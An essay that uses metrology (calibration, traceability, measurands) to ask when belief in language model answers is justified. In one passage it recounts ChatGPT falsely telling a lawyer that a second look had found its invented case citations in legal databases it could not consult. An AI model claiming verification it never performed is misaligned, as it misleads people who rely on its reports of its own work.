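# Scientific instruments and measurement as a model for believing AI outputs

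## Why people are justified in believing instruments

A measuring instrument, such as a thermometer, balance or clock, interacts with an object and ends in some state, such as a row of digits on a display, from which a person can infer something about that object. Metrologists, who study and apply the science of measurement, design instruments, check them against standards and work out how far their results may be wrong. A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a question or an instruction. Many people consult products that run on such models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, much as they would consult a gauge, and believe the reply. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) examines when a decision-maker is justified in acting on what a language model recommends. People have an answer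 to the matching question about instruments, and it is detailed enough to serve as a test for language models.

### From the indication to the outcome

A nurse puts a thermometer under a patient's tongue, reads 38.5°C and comes to believe that the patient has a fever. Something must justify her belief about the patient, because the digits directly reflect only the thermometer's state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes indications from measurement outcomes. An indication is the final state of an instrument. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object, which a person infers from indications and states with an uncertainty. The entry's example of an outcome is that an object has a mass of 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%. When a thermometer displays "38.5", those digits are the indication, and the outcome is a claim such as "This patient's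 temperature is 38.5 °C, give or take 0.2" (the 0.2 is invented).

Getting from the number on the display to the patient's temperature takes assumptions, most of which the nurse never spells out. The sensor must still respond to heat as it did when it left the factory. The temperature under the tongue must follow the temperature of the body, which is the measurand (the quantity people intend to measure). The surroundings must not distort the reading, as they would if the patient had just drunk hot tea. The people who once compared this thermometer with a better one must have done it properly. If any of these assumptions is false, the display looks the same but the measurement outcome is wrong.

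Suppose a laboratory compared the thermometer with a reference at 38 °C and found that it read 0.3 degrees too high, with an uncertainty of 0.1. A nurse who knows this will infer from a reading of 38.5 that the patient is at 38.2 ± 0.1 °C. A colleague who doesn't know it will infer 38.5 °C from the same indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that what people may infer from an indication depends on how they model the whole process of measurement. When metrologists measure a length, for instance, they use a theoretical equation to correct for the way the measuring rod expands with heat.

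Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that users need an instrument to be stable, meaning that its indications bear a constant relation to the world, and need a dependable way of turning those indications into beliefs. This largely answers a 2019 argument by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller that no instrument, not even an atomic clock, is perfectly accurate, so none is strictly reliable. If justified belief requires reliability, it follows that nobody justifiably believes a clock. Iizuka replies that a person who sees 1:55:06 on a clock believes only that it is about 1:55, or about two, and a small error doesn't make that belief false. Similarly, someone who always keeps a clock ten minutes fast can still learn the time from it, even though every indication is wrong. Nobody can learn the time from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast, because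 its error isn't constant.

### What the entitlement rests on

The nurse did not establish any of this herself, and Ernest Sosa's 2006 account of instrumental knowledge does not require her to. As Iizuka describes it, Sosa requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user be able to assume this non-arbitrarily. The nurse could meet the second requirement by having seen the instrument give good results many times, or by having heard from others that it does. Sosa holds that people may trust their senses by default but always need some rational basis for trusting an instrument.

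Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, criticizes Sosa for considering only the individual believer, without her social and technical surroundings, and for never explaining how she gets her evidence that the instrument is reliable. This seems right for the thermometer. The nurse's own experience is weaker evidence than it appears, because she rarely finds out what a patient's temperature really was. Years of use have taught her that the readings are plausible, but the evidence that they are correct is held mostly by other people, such as the manufacturer's laboratory staff and the hospital's technicians. That evidence depends on four conditions.

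One is calibration. Somebody has related the thermometer's indications to known standards, and users rely on that relation to get outcomes from new indications.

People also know how large the thermometer's errors are, whether it tends to read high or low, and how much its errors vary, and this pattern stays the same from one patient to the next.

Another part of the justification is understanding the mechanism well enough to say why heat changes a thermometer's digits and what else might change them. People disagree about how much understanding is enough. In 1995, Keith Lehrer expected the user to be able to defend an instrument against objections, but Freiman notes that he did not settle how much of its inner workings the user must know to do that.

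Finally, people have reason to believe an instrument when other instruments agree with it, preferably ones that work on a different principle. A mercury thermometer works by expansion, so using one to test whether things expand when they get warmer looks circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's solution is to calibrate it against a thermometer that doesn't depend on thermal expansion, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer.

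A source can have a high success rate and still have a bad error profile. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every pull of the cord. The parachute is statistically reliable but not safe, because an outcome is safe only when it could not easily have failed to occur. Pritchard holds that trust in an object requires safety, and argues that generative AI may be accurate with high probability and still be unsafe. This standard is demanding, and people reasonably rely on less when little is at stake. But the example highlights a peculiarity of good instruments. A thermometer is slightly wrong nearly every time, and its user knows roughly how wrong it can be. A source that is exactly right 99 times in 100 and wrong by any amount the other time is exactly right more often than the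 thermometer, but it may still be worse for somebody who has to act on a single reading.

### A reading and a speaker's word

Language models produce sentences, and people usually believe sentences because a speaker vouches for them. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot can meet neither of the usual requirements for such a speaker, competence and sincerity, because it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers think that believing a person is more like believing a gauge than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think a speaker reliable. Sosa goes further and treats language as an instrument people use to learn what others think, so that knowledge from testimony presupposes knowledge from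 instruments. Freiman keeps the two apart and rejects both labels for conversational AI. He argues that accounts of instruments deal with signs such as a fuel gauge or a green light and do not cover what a sentence asserts, while accounts of testimony assume a human speaker with intentions and responsibility. He proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Iizuka finds that category too sketchy because Freiman does not say when such a belief would be justified, and he sorts beliefs by what the recipient does. Someone who takes the output at face value regards the model as a testifier, while someone who interprets it as a symptom regards it as an instrument. In Iizuka's example, ChatGPT tended to translate the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese words for losing a fight or a lawsuit, and a user who had noticed the pattern could put the right term back.

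Iizuka's way of sorting is the most useful one for a comparison with measurement because it places the difference in how people use the output. The same text from the same model can serve either way. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly observes that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies, but that measurement, review and correction can apply once a person or an institution uses the output. Much of a thermometer's authority also comes from the people who maintain it.

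Most users do take the output at face value, or else ignore it. Iizuka works out what they can expect with a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the reader sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem the probability that a belief formed in this way is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

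With his illustrative values of *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9 this comes to about 0.93, so a discerning reader gets mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. With *b* = 0.5 the reader is guessing, and the result falls back to 0.6. The result therefore depends heavily on *b*, and there is reason to doubt that *b* is high. Magnus points out that readers often judge a text by its style, which works tolerably well with human authors because people who learn to write like physicists generally learn some physics too. A language model can produce the style whether or not the content is true. The nurse is in a better position than such a reader because other people limited the thermometer's errors before it reached her, so she does not have to tell good readings from bad by how they look.

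### How a language model produces an answer

For a language model, the indication is the text it outputs. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes how one author asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. ChatGPT output 1802, while Google's search page gave the correct date, 1503. The output "1802" was a real state of the program, but the inference from it to the painting's date needed support.

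A language model produces text about one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often less than a word. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of "Ja", "ck" and "son". Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. It learns to do this in pre-training. As Heersmink and colleagues describe it, the training algorithm takes a sequence of words from the collected text, predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the predictions are accurate enough.

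The system still has to pick a token using these probabilities. Usually it draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. In the standard method, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. The table shows the effect on invented probabilities for the word after "The capital of Australia is", treating each city as one token.

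| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 96% | 80% | 59% |
| Sydney | 3% | 15% | 26% |
| Melbourne | under 1% | 5% | 15% |

At a temperature of 1, this model would name Sydney about 15 times in 100, in the same tone it uses when it names Canberra. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a sentence that begins with Sydney will tend to continue about Sydney. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* concludes that whenever the temperature is above zero, the same question can get inconsistent answers on different occasions, with nothing in the context to explain the change. A reader can accept this conclusion without accepting that the outputs are meaningless.

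After pre-training, developers train the model further so that it gives useful replies instead of merely continuing a text. This post-training uses sample answers, human judgments of the model's outputs and, for many recent models, automatic rewards for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. Some of the work is menial. Magnus mentions workers in Kenya whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired through a subcontractor to tag offensive passages. All of this work changes the probabilities from which the system samples.

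The prompt also affects a language model's replies. It includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and, in most products, instructions from the developer that the user does not see. Magnus observes that adding "be careful and answer truthfully" shifts the statistics of the reply, just as any other words would. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* cites several studies in which seemingly irrelevant features of the context altered a model's judgments. Metrologists use the term "influence quantity" for something other than the quantity being measured that changes an instrument's reading. Room temperature is the usual example, and the wording of the prompt is an influence quantity for a language model.

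A product's name also does not refer to a single instrument. Developers retrain and adjust the model behind ChatGPT without changing the name, and its measured accuracy implies nothing about Gemini's. When a chatbot stops giving a well-known wrong answer, outsiders often cannot tell whether it has improved in general or whether, as Magnus puts it, somebody "tweaked" it to avoid that one mistake.

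Many current systems also let the model search the web or run program code, and add the results to the text from which it predicts. An arithmetical answer may then come from an ordinary calculation, and a date from a page that the user can open. Assessing such an answer means assessing the whole system, including the search engine and the pages it found. It matters a good deal whether the model used these tools, and the answer itself may be a poor guide to that. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers who had cited nonexistent judicial opinions generated by ChatGPT. The opinions were confabulations, fluent and specific falsehoods often called hallucinations. As Magnus recounts, one lawyer tried to verify the opinions by questioning ChatGPT itself. It answered that a second look had turned them up in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

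## What a language model's answer would be a measurement of

Nurses use a clinical thermometer to measure body temperature, which is what it was designed for, so it is clear what it measures. A chatbot wasn't designed to measure any one thing. People ask it about capitals, tax rules and rashes, and each reply looks like a claim about the subject of the question. Whether they can treat the reply as a measurement of that subject depends on what causes the chatbot to give that reply rather than another.

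### Defining the measurand

Luca Mari's encyclopedia article *Measurement* describes measuring as a process people design, in which they identify the property they intend to measure, called the measurand, and find its value under the conditions at the time. The intention matters because the same instrument can be used to measure different things. A thermometer can measure the temperature of a patient or of a bath, and you can't tell which from the digits alone.

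The population of Lagos depends on what is being counted. Lagos can mean the Nigerian state or the continuous built-up area, which extends past the state's border. The answer also depends on the date, because the city is growing, and on the rule for counting people who work there during the week and live elsewhere. Suppose a perfect count would give 14 million people under one reasonable definition, 16 million under another and 19 million under a third (all invented figures). Better counting couldn't reduce this range of 5 million, because it comes from not specifying which definition to use. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. Even the length of a steel rod has some if the definition doesn't specify the rod's temperature.

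If a model gives the population of Lagos as "about 16 million" without stating a boundary or a date, a user who compares it with an official figure of 14 million can't tell whether the model was wrong or the two numbers use different definitions. She can ask for the population of Lagos State on a particular day, but the model's answer may not depend on the boundary or date she specifies.

### Four candidates and a test

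The obvious candidate for what the answer measures is the fact the user asked about. The answer might instead measure what people wrote about that fact in the training text. Or it might measure a disposition of the trained assistant, meaning what it tends to output about that fact after post-training, across many wordings of the question. The last candidate is the model's probability distribution, from which the system drew this answer to this prompt.

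In *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, Mallory (2025) gives a philosophical defense of the claim that language models are measuring devices in which chance plays a part. The chapter appears in *Communicating with AI* (2026), whose publisher asks whether chatbots are partners in communication or instruments that measure and model language. Even if a model measures language, it does not follow that it measures facts about Lagos, so each candidate for what it measures needs to be tested separately.

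Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a psychological test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. A bathroom scale meets the same criterion, because a heavier person compresses its spring further. Correlation is not enough. Children's shoe sizes go up with their vocabularies, since both increase with age, but a shoe gauge doesn't measure vocabulary, because teaching a child new words doesn't make her feet grow.

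### The fact the user asked about

Lagos has a population once somebody has fixed the boundary and the date, so the attribute exists, but changes in it don't always cause changes in a language model's answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers fix the corpus, the body of training text, before training begins. If half a million people move to Lagos after that, a model that answers from its weights alone gives the same answer as before, with the same probabilities. A nurse would discard a thermometer that kept displaying 37.0 while a patient's fever rose.

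The model's answer still has some causal link to Lagos's past population, through a long chain of counting and writing. If Lagos had been half as large in the years before training, census-takers would have counted fewer people, other people would have written down smaller numbers, and the model would very probably output a smaller number too.

Many ordinary beliefs depend on facts in the same roundabout way, and a hypothetical study in *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) helps to show why this falls short of measurement. In the example, researchers try to determine the surface temperature of the sun by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. However large and careful the survey, it measures what people think the temperature is. Some respondents may be roughly right because they remember a figure that originally came from astronomers. But respondents' answers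 differ because their schooling differed, and a change in the sun would not affect the results until astronomers had noticed it and the public had heard about it.

Mari's account does not count an answer from the weights as a measurement, for a related reason. He distinguishes measuring, which compares the object directly or indirectly with measurement standards, from computing a value using values already at hand. Someone who multiplies a car's speed by the duration of its journey has measured the distance only if she obtained the speed and the duration from that actual journey. If she worked only with pen and paper, she has calculated a distance without measuring it. A model working from its weights is in a similar position, since it has no contact with Lagos when the user asks.

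This describes the kind of process users are dealing with, not its accuracy. Mari remarks that a highly qualified expert's opinion can be better than a measurement with a cheap instrument. A model's figure for the population of Lagos could likewise be better than a clumsy head count, but the user would need a different reason to believe it than she has for believing a thermometer.

### What people wrote

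The training text does better on the causal test. It exists, and if the developers doubled every figure for Lagos in it and trained the model again, the new model would output larger figures. Matching text is also what pre-training is for. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution that people create in order to approximate the distribution of strings in a language. The yardstick is relative entropy,

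*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where *p*(*w*) is the probability of a string *w* in the language, *q*(*w*) is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all strings. *D* is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A model can match this target exactly and still usually be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that when people complete the sentence "The population of Lagos is", 60% of them write 15 million, 30% write 21 million and 10% write 17 million, and that 17 million is correct. A model with *D* = 0 on these completions gives the correct figure one time in ten. Another model gives the correct figure a probability of 90% and each of the others 5%. Its relative entropy is about 1.8 (using natural logarithms), so by the standard of pre-training it is much worse than the first. The difference between matching what people write and giving the correct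 figure does no harm when most writers agree and are right, but if they copy an old figure from one another, a model can reproduce their text perfectly and still mislead people about Lagos.

One could reply that the answer does measure the fact. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* treats a language as including both the text people observe and an underlying structure they don't, and holds that large models are models of both. The best way to predict what people write about Lagos may well be to represent something about Lagos, which would help explain why models are right as often as they are. But that representation would be of Lagos as people had described it by the time the corpus closed, so it would not change if half a million more people arrived later.

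It is also unclear which property of the text an answer would measure. It can't simply be how often each figure occurs, because developers choose and filter the text, and post-training then changes the model's probabilities.

### The model itself

Developers could train an assistant to give a cautious range whenever someone asks about a population. Its answers about Lagos would then change because its disposition had changed, even though Lagos and the corpus had not.

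The probability distribution passes the test most clearly. It exists, because the computer calculates it as a list of numbers, and a different distribution produces different outputs. A single answer measures it badly because it is only one draw. In the earlier example, an invented model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with a probability of 80%. If somebody asks it 100 times in fresh conversations, the share of replies naming Canberra has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so it will usually fall between 72% and 88%. The sampling temperature is an influence quantity in this procedure. At a temperature of 2, asking 100 times would give a share near 59%, and a researcher who didn't know the setting would infer the wrong distribution.

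With some models, researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of asking 100 times. Asking the model in words for the probability of an answer is a different procedure, because it produces only more text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) takes its title from this difference.

The 80% is the probability of a token, which isn't obviously the same as the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. A model could divide its probability between replies that begin with "Canberra" and replies that begin with "The capital", which would lower its probability for the token "Canberra" without any greater doubt about the capital. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, observe that researchers commonly attribute credences, or degrees of confidence in a proposition, to language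 models. They argue that researchers generally mean this literally, as a description of facts about the models, but that the theoretical basis for it is unclear. The token's probability exists, but by Borsboom's condition a credence must also exist before anything can measure it.

The assistant's disposition is harder to measure than a single distribution because it covers many prompts. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare models, sample part of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score alone measures at best a model's performance relative to one data set and one concrete learning problem, and that broader conclusions need additional assumptions.

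So the candidates that best meet the causal condition are the ones few users ask about. A researcher who studies language models may want to know the distribution, but somebody planning a water supply for Lagos wants to know how many people live there.

### Search and sensors

Web search changes the result of the test, because a change in the population can then change the output without retraining. When half a million people move to Lagos, a statistics office may eventually publish a higher estimate. If the system's search engine finds that page, the answer goes up.

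This link has weaknesses. The newest estimate may be several years old, and the search engine may rank a popular page with an older estimate higher. If two pages use different boundaries, the model may combine the number from one with the date from the other. In any case, the office's staff did the counting, not the model. A user who opens the page can at least see which definition the staff used.

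A sensor can shorten the chain between the world and a model's answer. *From Truth to Trust* (Nagarjuna, 2026) discusses the text "CO2 concentration: 421 ppm" (parts per million). Anyone who knows the terms can understand it, wherever it came from. Nagarjuna calls it grounded only if a calibrated instrument has responded to carbon dioxide in the air and a validated chain connects that response to the text. Suppose a program copies a CO2 sensor's current reading into the prompt, and a user asks whether the room needs airing. The reply can then vary with the air in the room, but the sensor does the measuring and the model serves as an elaborate display for the reading.

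A language model that relays a sensor reading from its prompt can output something other than that reading. It might convert the units wrongly or give a figure that is common in its training text. The user could not tell by looking, since "421 ppm" looks the same whether it came from the sensor or from the model's weights. An engineer can find out by changing the reading in the prompt to 900 and checking whether the reply follows. One such trial is weak evidence, but it does test whether the reply depends on the reading, because it changes only the reading.

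### Answers that are not quantities

Comparing a model's answers to instrument readings is usually harder than it is for population or carbon dioxide, because answers such as "Canberra", a diagnosis, a translation or the name of a plant are not quantities. Nobody can average two capitals or put a margin of error on "Canberra".

Some of these answers concern what metrologists call nominal properties, which have no order or size. Blood group is an example, and determining such a property is called nominal examination. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the standard dictionary of the field, adds a chapter on nominal properties with their own versions of calibration, traceability and uncertainty. Most of the new entries come from an earlier vocabulary for clinical laboratories. The draft keeps the existing definition of measurement, which excludes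 nominal examination. It went out for a vote that was due to close on 14 July 2026.

For example, a laboratory can check a blood-group test by running it on samples whose groups it already knows and recording how its results compare with the known groups. Suppose the test labels 99% of group A samples and 2% of other samples as A (invented figures). The uncertainty of a new result is then the probability that it is in the wrong category, whereas the uncertainty of a length measurement is a distance. If half of all patients have group A, a result of "A" is right about 98% of the time, since 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98. If only one patient in ten has group A, the same result is right about 85% of the time, since 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.018) ≈ 0.85.

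A language model that sorts letters into complaints and other letters could go through the same procedure. The procedure needs a fixed list of possible values, which Mari explains must exclude one another and together cover every case. A question such as "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" has no such list. Historians can still judge the answer as an argument, but they could not use a set of reference samples to find out what proportion of such arguments are correct. Much of what people ask chatbots is of this kind, so neither nominal examination nor measurement applies to it.

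### Good answers to a slightly different question

A system can pass its tests and still be a bad measure of what researchers want to know. In *The predictive reframing of machine learning applications*, Mussgnug (2022) argues that machine learning researchers habitually turn measurement problems into prediction problems, and that this changes what they are trying to achieve. In his example, researchers want to know how poor people are, but they train a program to predict the results of existing surveys and count it a success if its predictions correlate well with those results.

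Suppose the program works from satellite pictures and has learned that villages with metal roofs are usually richer. If a drought ruins the farmers of one village, their roofs don't change, so the program's estimate doesn't either. Its average error may still be small because droughts are rare. Mussgnug worries that framing the task as prediction hides how the errors relate to poverty itself. Errors concentrated in newly ruined villages would be especially bad for a relief agency. A chatbot that scores well on questions whose answers seldom change can have the same problem.

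Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a bias that better data of the same kind would not remove. Target specification bias arises when the variable that developers use as the target doesn't match the one that decision-makers have in mind. Tal attributes this mismatch to decision-makers usually wanting to predict what would happen in circumstances other than the actual ones. For example, a doctor might want to know how likely a patient is to die if the hospital sends him home. The hospital's records show how many similar patients died, but the staff treated the sickest of them at once and saved many. A program that predicts the recorded deaths perfectly could then rate such a patient as low-risk because similar patients survived with treatment, and the doctor might rely on that rating to send him home without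 it.

For one kind of legal question, the training text looks like exactly the right thing to measure. Courts often have to decide what a word in a contract or statute ordinarily means, which is a fact about how people use language. In two concurring opinions from 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Supporters of this method argue that the models draw on huge amounts of data about contemporary usage.

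Grimmelmann and colleagues reject the method as it stands. They complain that small changes to the prompt or settings can reverse the results, but also hold that a perfectly repeatable result could still measure the wrong thing. The measurand is how the relevant community of speakers understands the word, and a model's text prediction is evidence of that understanding only if it corresponds to those speakers' judgments. In their view, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the method more reliable by measuring a model's output probabilities precisely, but did not explain why those probabilities should measure meaning.

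This objection seems right, but it suggests an experiment. Researchers could ask a representative sample of speakers whether various activities count as landscaping, put the same cases to a model, and see how closely the answers agree and where they differ. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare the method with trademark surveys, which courts already accept, and with legal corpus linguistics, which studies words in large collections of text and has yet to win acceptance. Good agreement on many words would give a judge some reason to consult the model about another word of the same sort. Until somebody has shown such agreement, the judge has to guess how the model's output about "landscaping" relates to what people mean by the word.

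### The printed table

A defender of chatbots could reply that people can learn from a source that isn't a measuring instrument. A printed table of city populations has no measurand of its own, nobody calibrates it, and its figures stay the same when people move, but readers still learn the population of Lagos from it. Even Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, who argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the outputs have no literal meaning, accept that people can gain knowledge from them.

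The reply is correct, but a defender who compares a chatbot to a table gives up the claim that the chatbot is an instrument. A table conveys knowledge because somebody counted the people of Lagos and others copied the result faithfully. Metrologists recognize such sources, and the draft vocabulary lists reference data in its chapter on measurement standards and traceability. But the reader's justification then rests on the original count and on the copying, so the defender must give the user a reason to think that the figure on the screen still matches the census.

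For a printed table, that reason is fairly easy to give. The heading states the boundary and the date, and a note names the census, which a reader can look up. The printer copies each row separately, so a mistake about Lagos doesn't spread to Nairobi. Training a language model instead adjusts one set of weights to fit all the text at once, and leaves no row for Lagos that anyone could compare with the census. When nobody has counted a town, a table leaves its figure blank, but a language model can still give a number that looks like all the others, much as ChatGPT gave the two lawyers cases that no court had decided.

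## Calibration and traceability in the laboratory

A nurse can't check a patient's temperature against an existing record, the way a reader can check the row for Lagos in a printed table against the census it came from. Laboratory staff instead test the thermometer at known temperatures and use the results to work out what its other readings mean.

### From known temperatures to new readings

OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the edition that the 2026 draft would replace, defines calibration as a two-step operation. Someone first relates the known values of measurement standards, which can be objects or procedures, to the instrument's readings for them. They then use that information to work out how to convert a new reading into a measurement result. Both steps involve uncertainty, because even the standards' values are known only within limits.

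Suppose a technician puts a thermometer in melting ice, at 0 °C, and it shows 0.4. In boiling water at normal atmospheric pressure, at 100 °C, it shows 99.2. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.) The indication has risen by 98.8 while the temperature has risen by 100 degrees. If it rises steadily in between, the thermometer's indication *y* at a temperature *t* is

*y* = 0.4 + 0.988 *t*.

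To use the thermometer, she needs this equation the other way round:

*t* = (*y* − 0.4) / 0.988.

A reading of 80.0 therefore corresponds to (80.0 − 0.4) / 98.8 × 100 = 80.6 °C, so the uncorrected reading is 0.6 degrees too low.

*Modelling of Networked Measuring Systems* (2023) calls the equation that gives an instrument's indication from its cause a forward model, and treats evaluating a measurement as solving the inverse problem. Some forward models have no inverse. For example, water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C and then expands, so the water in a water thermometer would stand at the same height at two different temperatures, and the user couldn't tell which one it was.

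The answers a language model gives from its weights don't change as Lagos grows, but they do differ between cities, so a researcher could try to calibrate the model across cities. The researcher could ask for the populations of 200 towns with a recent census, plot the answers against the counts, and use the curve to correct the model's figure for a town that nobody has counted. This would be a real calibration, but a risky one, because the model may have learned the census figures for those 200 towns in training. The curve may then not apply to the uncounted town, which had no census figure to learn.

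OIML notes that people often mistake the first step for the whole of calibration. Benchmarking usually stops there too, without providing a rule for what to infer from the model's next answer. OIML also separates calibration from adjustment. If the technician turns a screw until the thermometer shows 0.0 in ice, she has adjusted it, but she still has to find out what it shows at other temperatures. Developers who retrain a model on the questions it got wrong have likewise adjusted it. In machine learning, "calibration" often refers instead to confidence calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches the proportion that are right.

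### Between the two points

The technician tested the thermometer at two temperatures and assumed a straight line between them. Any two points lie on a straight line, so her data could not have shown that the assumption was wrong.

Suppose she now adds a bath at exactly 50 °C. The line predicts an indication of 49.8, but the thermometer shows 50.3. Her old formula would give 50.5 °C, half a degree too high, even though she calibrated the thermometer correctly at both ends. The error would be hard to see on an ordinary graph, where half a degree is a two-hundredth of the height. *Instrument calibration over a regime*, from the handbook of NIST, the American national metrology institute, warns that a curved response may look straight over a large interval. It recommends plotting the differences between the indications and the known values instead. Here those differences are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.8.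 A straight line between the outer two would pass through −0.2 in the middle, so the bend is obvious.

With more baths, the technician could fit a calibration curve. NIST notes that some calibration curves have a theoretical basis and others are developed by trial and error. Both kinds may fit equally well at the temperatures she tested. A theoretical basis gives her a better reason to trust the curve between those temperatures, but she should be wary of using either kind at 150 °C.

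### Following the chain

The technician needed a bath "at exactly 50 °C", so somebody must have measured it with a better thermometer, which somebody else had calibrated. Metrologists call a result traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. The reference can be a standard, a measurement procedure or the definition of a unit.

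A calibration service might compare a school laboratory's stopwatch with an electronic timer, which it has already compared with the signal from an atomic clock at a national institute. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) draws on work by the philosopher Eran Tal to describe the upper end of this chain. The institutes' staff calibrate their everyday atomic clocks against caesium clocks, which are too complex to run continuously. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom at absolute zero. Physicists cannot probe an atom at absolute zero, so they use a model of the clock to estimate how far the real atoms depart from the ideal one, and correct for the difference.

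At the top of the chain is Coordinated Universal Time, the world's common time scale. Specialists calculate it afterwards as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, rather than taking it from a single master clock, and they give more weight to clocks that have agreed better with the average in the past. Isaac mentions a possible objection that this coordinates activities across the globe but is not a measurement, since the length of the second is a matter of definition. Either way, if the student's stopwatch and another school's both have a chain to this reference, the two schools can compare their results without bringing the stopwatches together.

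The uncertainty necessarily grows from one calibration to the next. If the service's timer is good to a hundredth of a second, calibration against it can't make the stopwatch good to a thousandth. The records must at least give the uncertainty of each calibration. OIML says that the international body for laboratory accreditation looks for a documented uncertainty, a documented procedure, accredited competence and set calibration intervals, as well as the chain of calibrations. Even then, traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody has made a mistake.

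Chatbots that search the web often link to their sources, but these links provide traceability only in a looser sense. OIML cautions that people also use the word "traceability" for the history of a document or a sample. A link leads the user back to a page, and if that page belongs to a statistics office that describes its count and its likely error, she can follow the chain further. But how often the chatbot miscopies or misreads such pages is unknown unless someone has tested that system on that task. When the model answers from its weights, the user has no chain to follow.

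### Reference materials and return visits

Anyone can make melting ice to calibrate a thermometer, but a hospital laboratory that measures glucose in blood needs a standard that resembles blood. It can buy a certified reference material, a substance whose certificate states the value of a property, the uncertainty of that value and its traceability. The producer has to make the substance uniform, because each customer tests only a small part of it. OIML gives the example of checking that a material is homogeneous down to portions of 10 milligrams. The laboratory's staff run the material through their analyzer as they would a patient's sample and compare the result with the certified value.

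Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013), in *Calibration*, describe similar work in other sciences. Pharmacologists in Strasbourg relate known quantities of cytokine, a protein that cells use to signal to one another, to the outputs of a standard test. They then use the resulting curve to convert later outputs into quantities. Astronomers point their instruments at celestial objects whose properties they already know well, which they call calibration sources. The pharmacologists' reasoning is the same, though they denied that they were calibrating anything because they kept the word for material instruments such as pipettes.

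For a language model, the closest equivalent to a reference material is a set of questions with checked answers. Its usefulness depends on who checked the answers and how, and on whether the questions resemble the ones users will ask. Metrologists also have to consider whether a validation matches the intended use. In another of OIML's examples, a procedure ordinarily used to measure nitrogen in water needs separate validation before anyone relies on it for human serum.

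A calibration also goes out of date. Sensors age and people drop instruments, so laboratories set an interval after which each instrument must be recalibrated. Suppose the thermometer that showed 99.2 in boiling water shows 99.7 a year later. The technician can correct its readings from then on, but she doesn't know when the change happened, so the past year's readings near 100 °C may be wrong by up to half a degree. If that matters, she will have the thermometer recalibrated after six months next time. Fixed intervals work well for instruments that change slowly, but a chatbot's developer can replace the model overnight, so its user would need a new calibration whenever the model changed.

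### Calibration as modelling

When the thermometer showed 50.3 in the 50 °C bath, the technician blamed her straight line. But the bath might not have been at 50 °C, or she might not have left the thermometer in it long enough. She couldn't tell from the three numbers which of these was at fault.

Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, bases his account on such choices. He argues that calibrating means constructing models of the measurement process, deriving predictions from them and testing those predictions. The technician's model assumes that the indication rises linearly, that the ice is at 0 °C and that room temperature has no effect. Its prediction of 49.8 failed, so she looks for the revision that best fits everything else she knows, perhaps by putting a second thermometer in the same bath. For Tal, measurement outcomes are the ranges of values that make such models predict most accurately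 and cohere best with one another.

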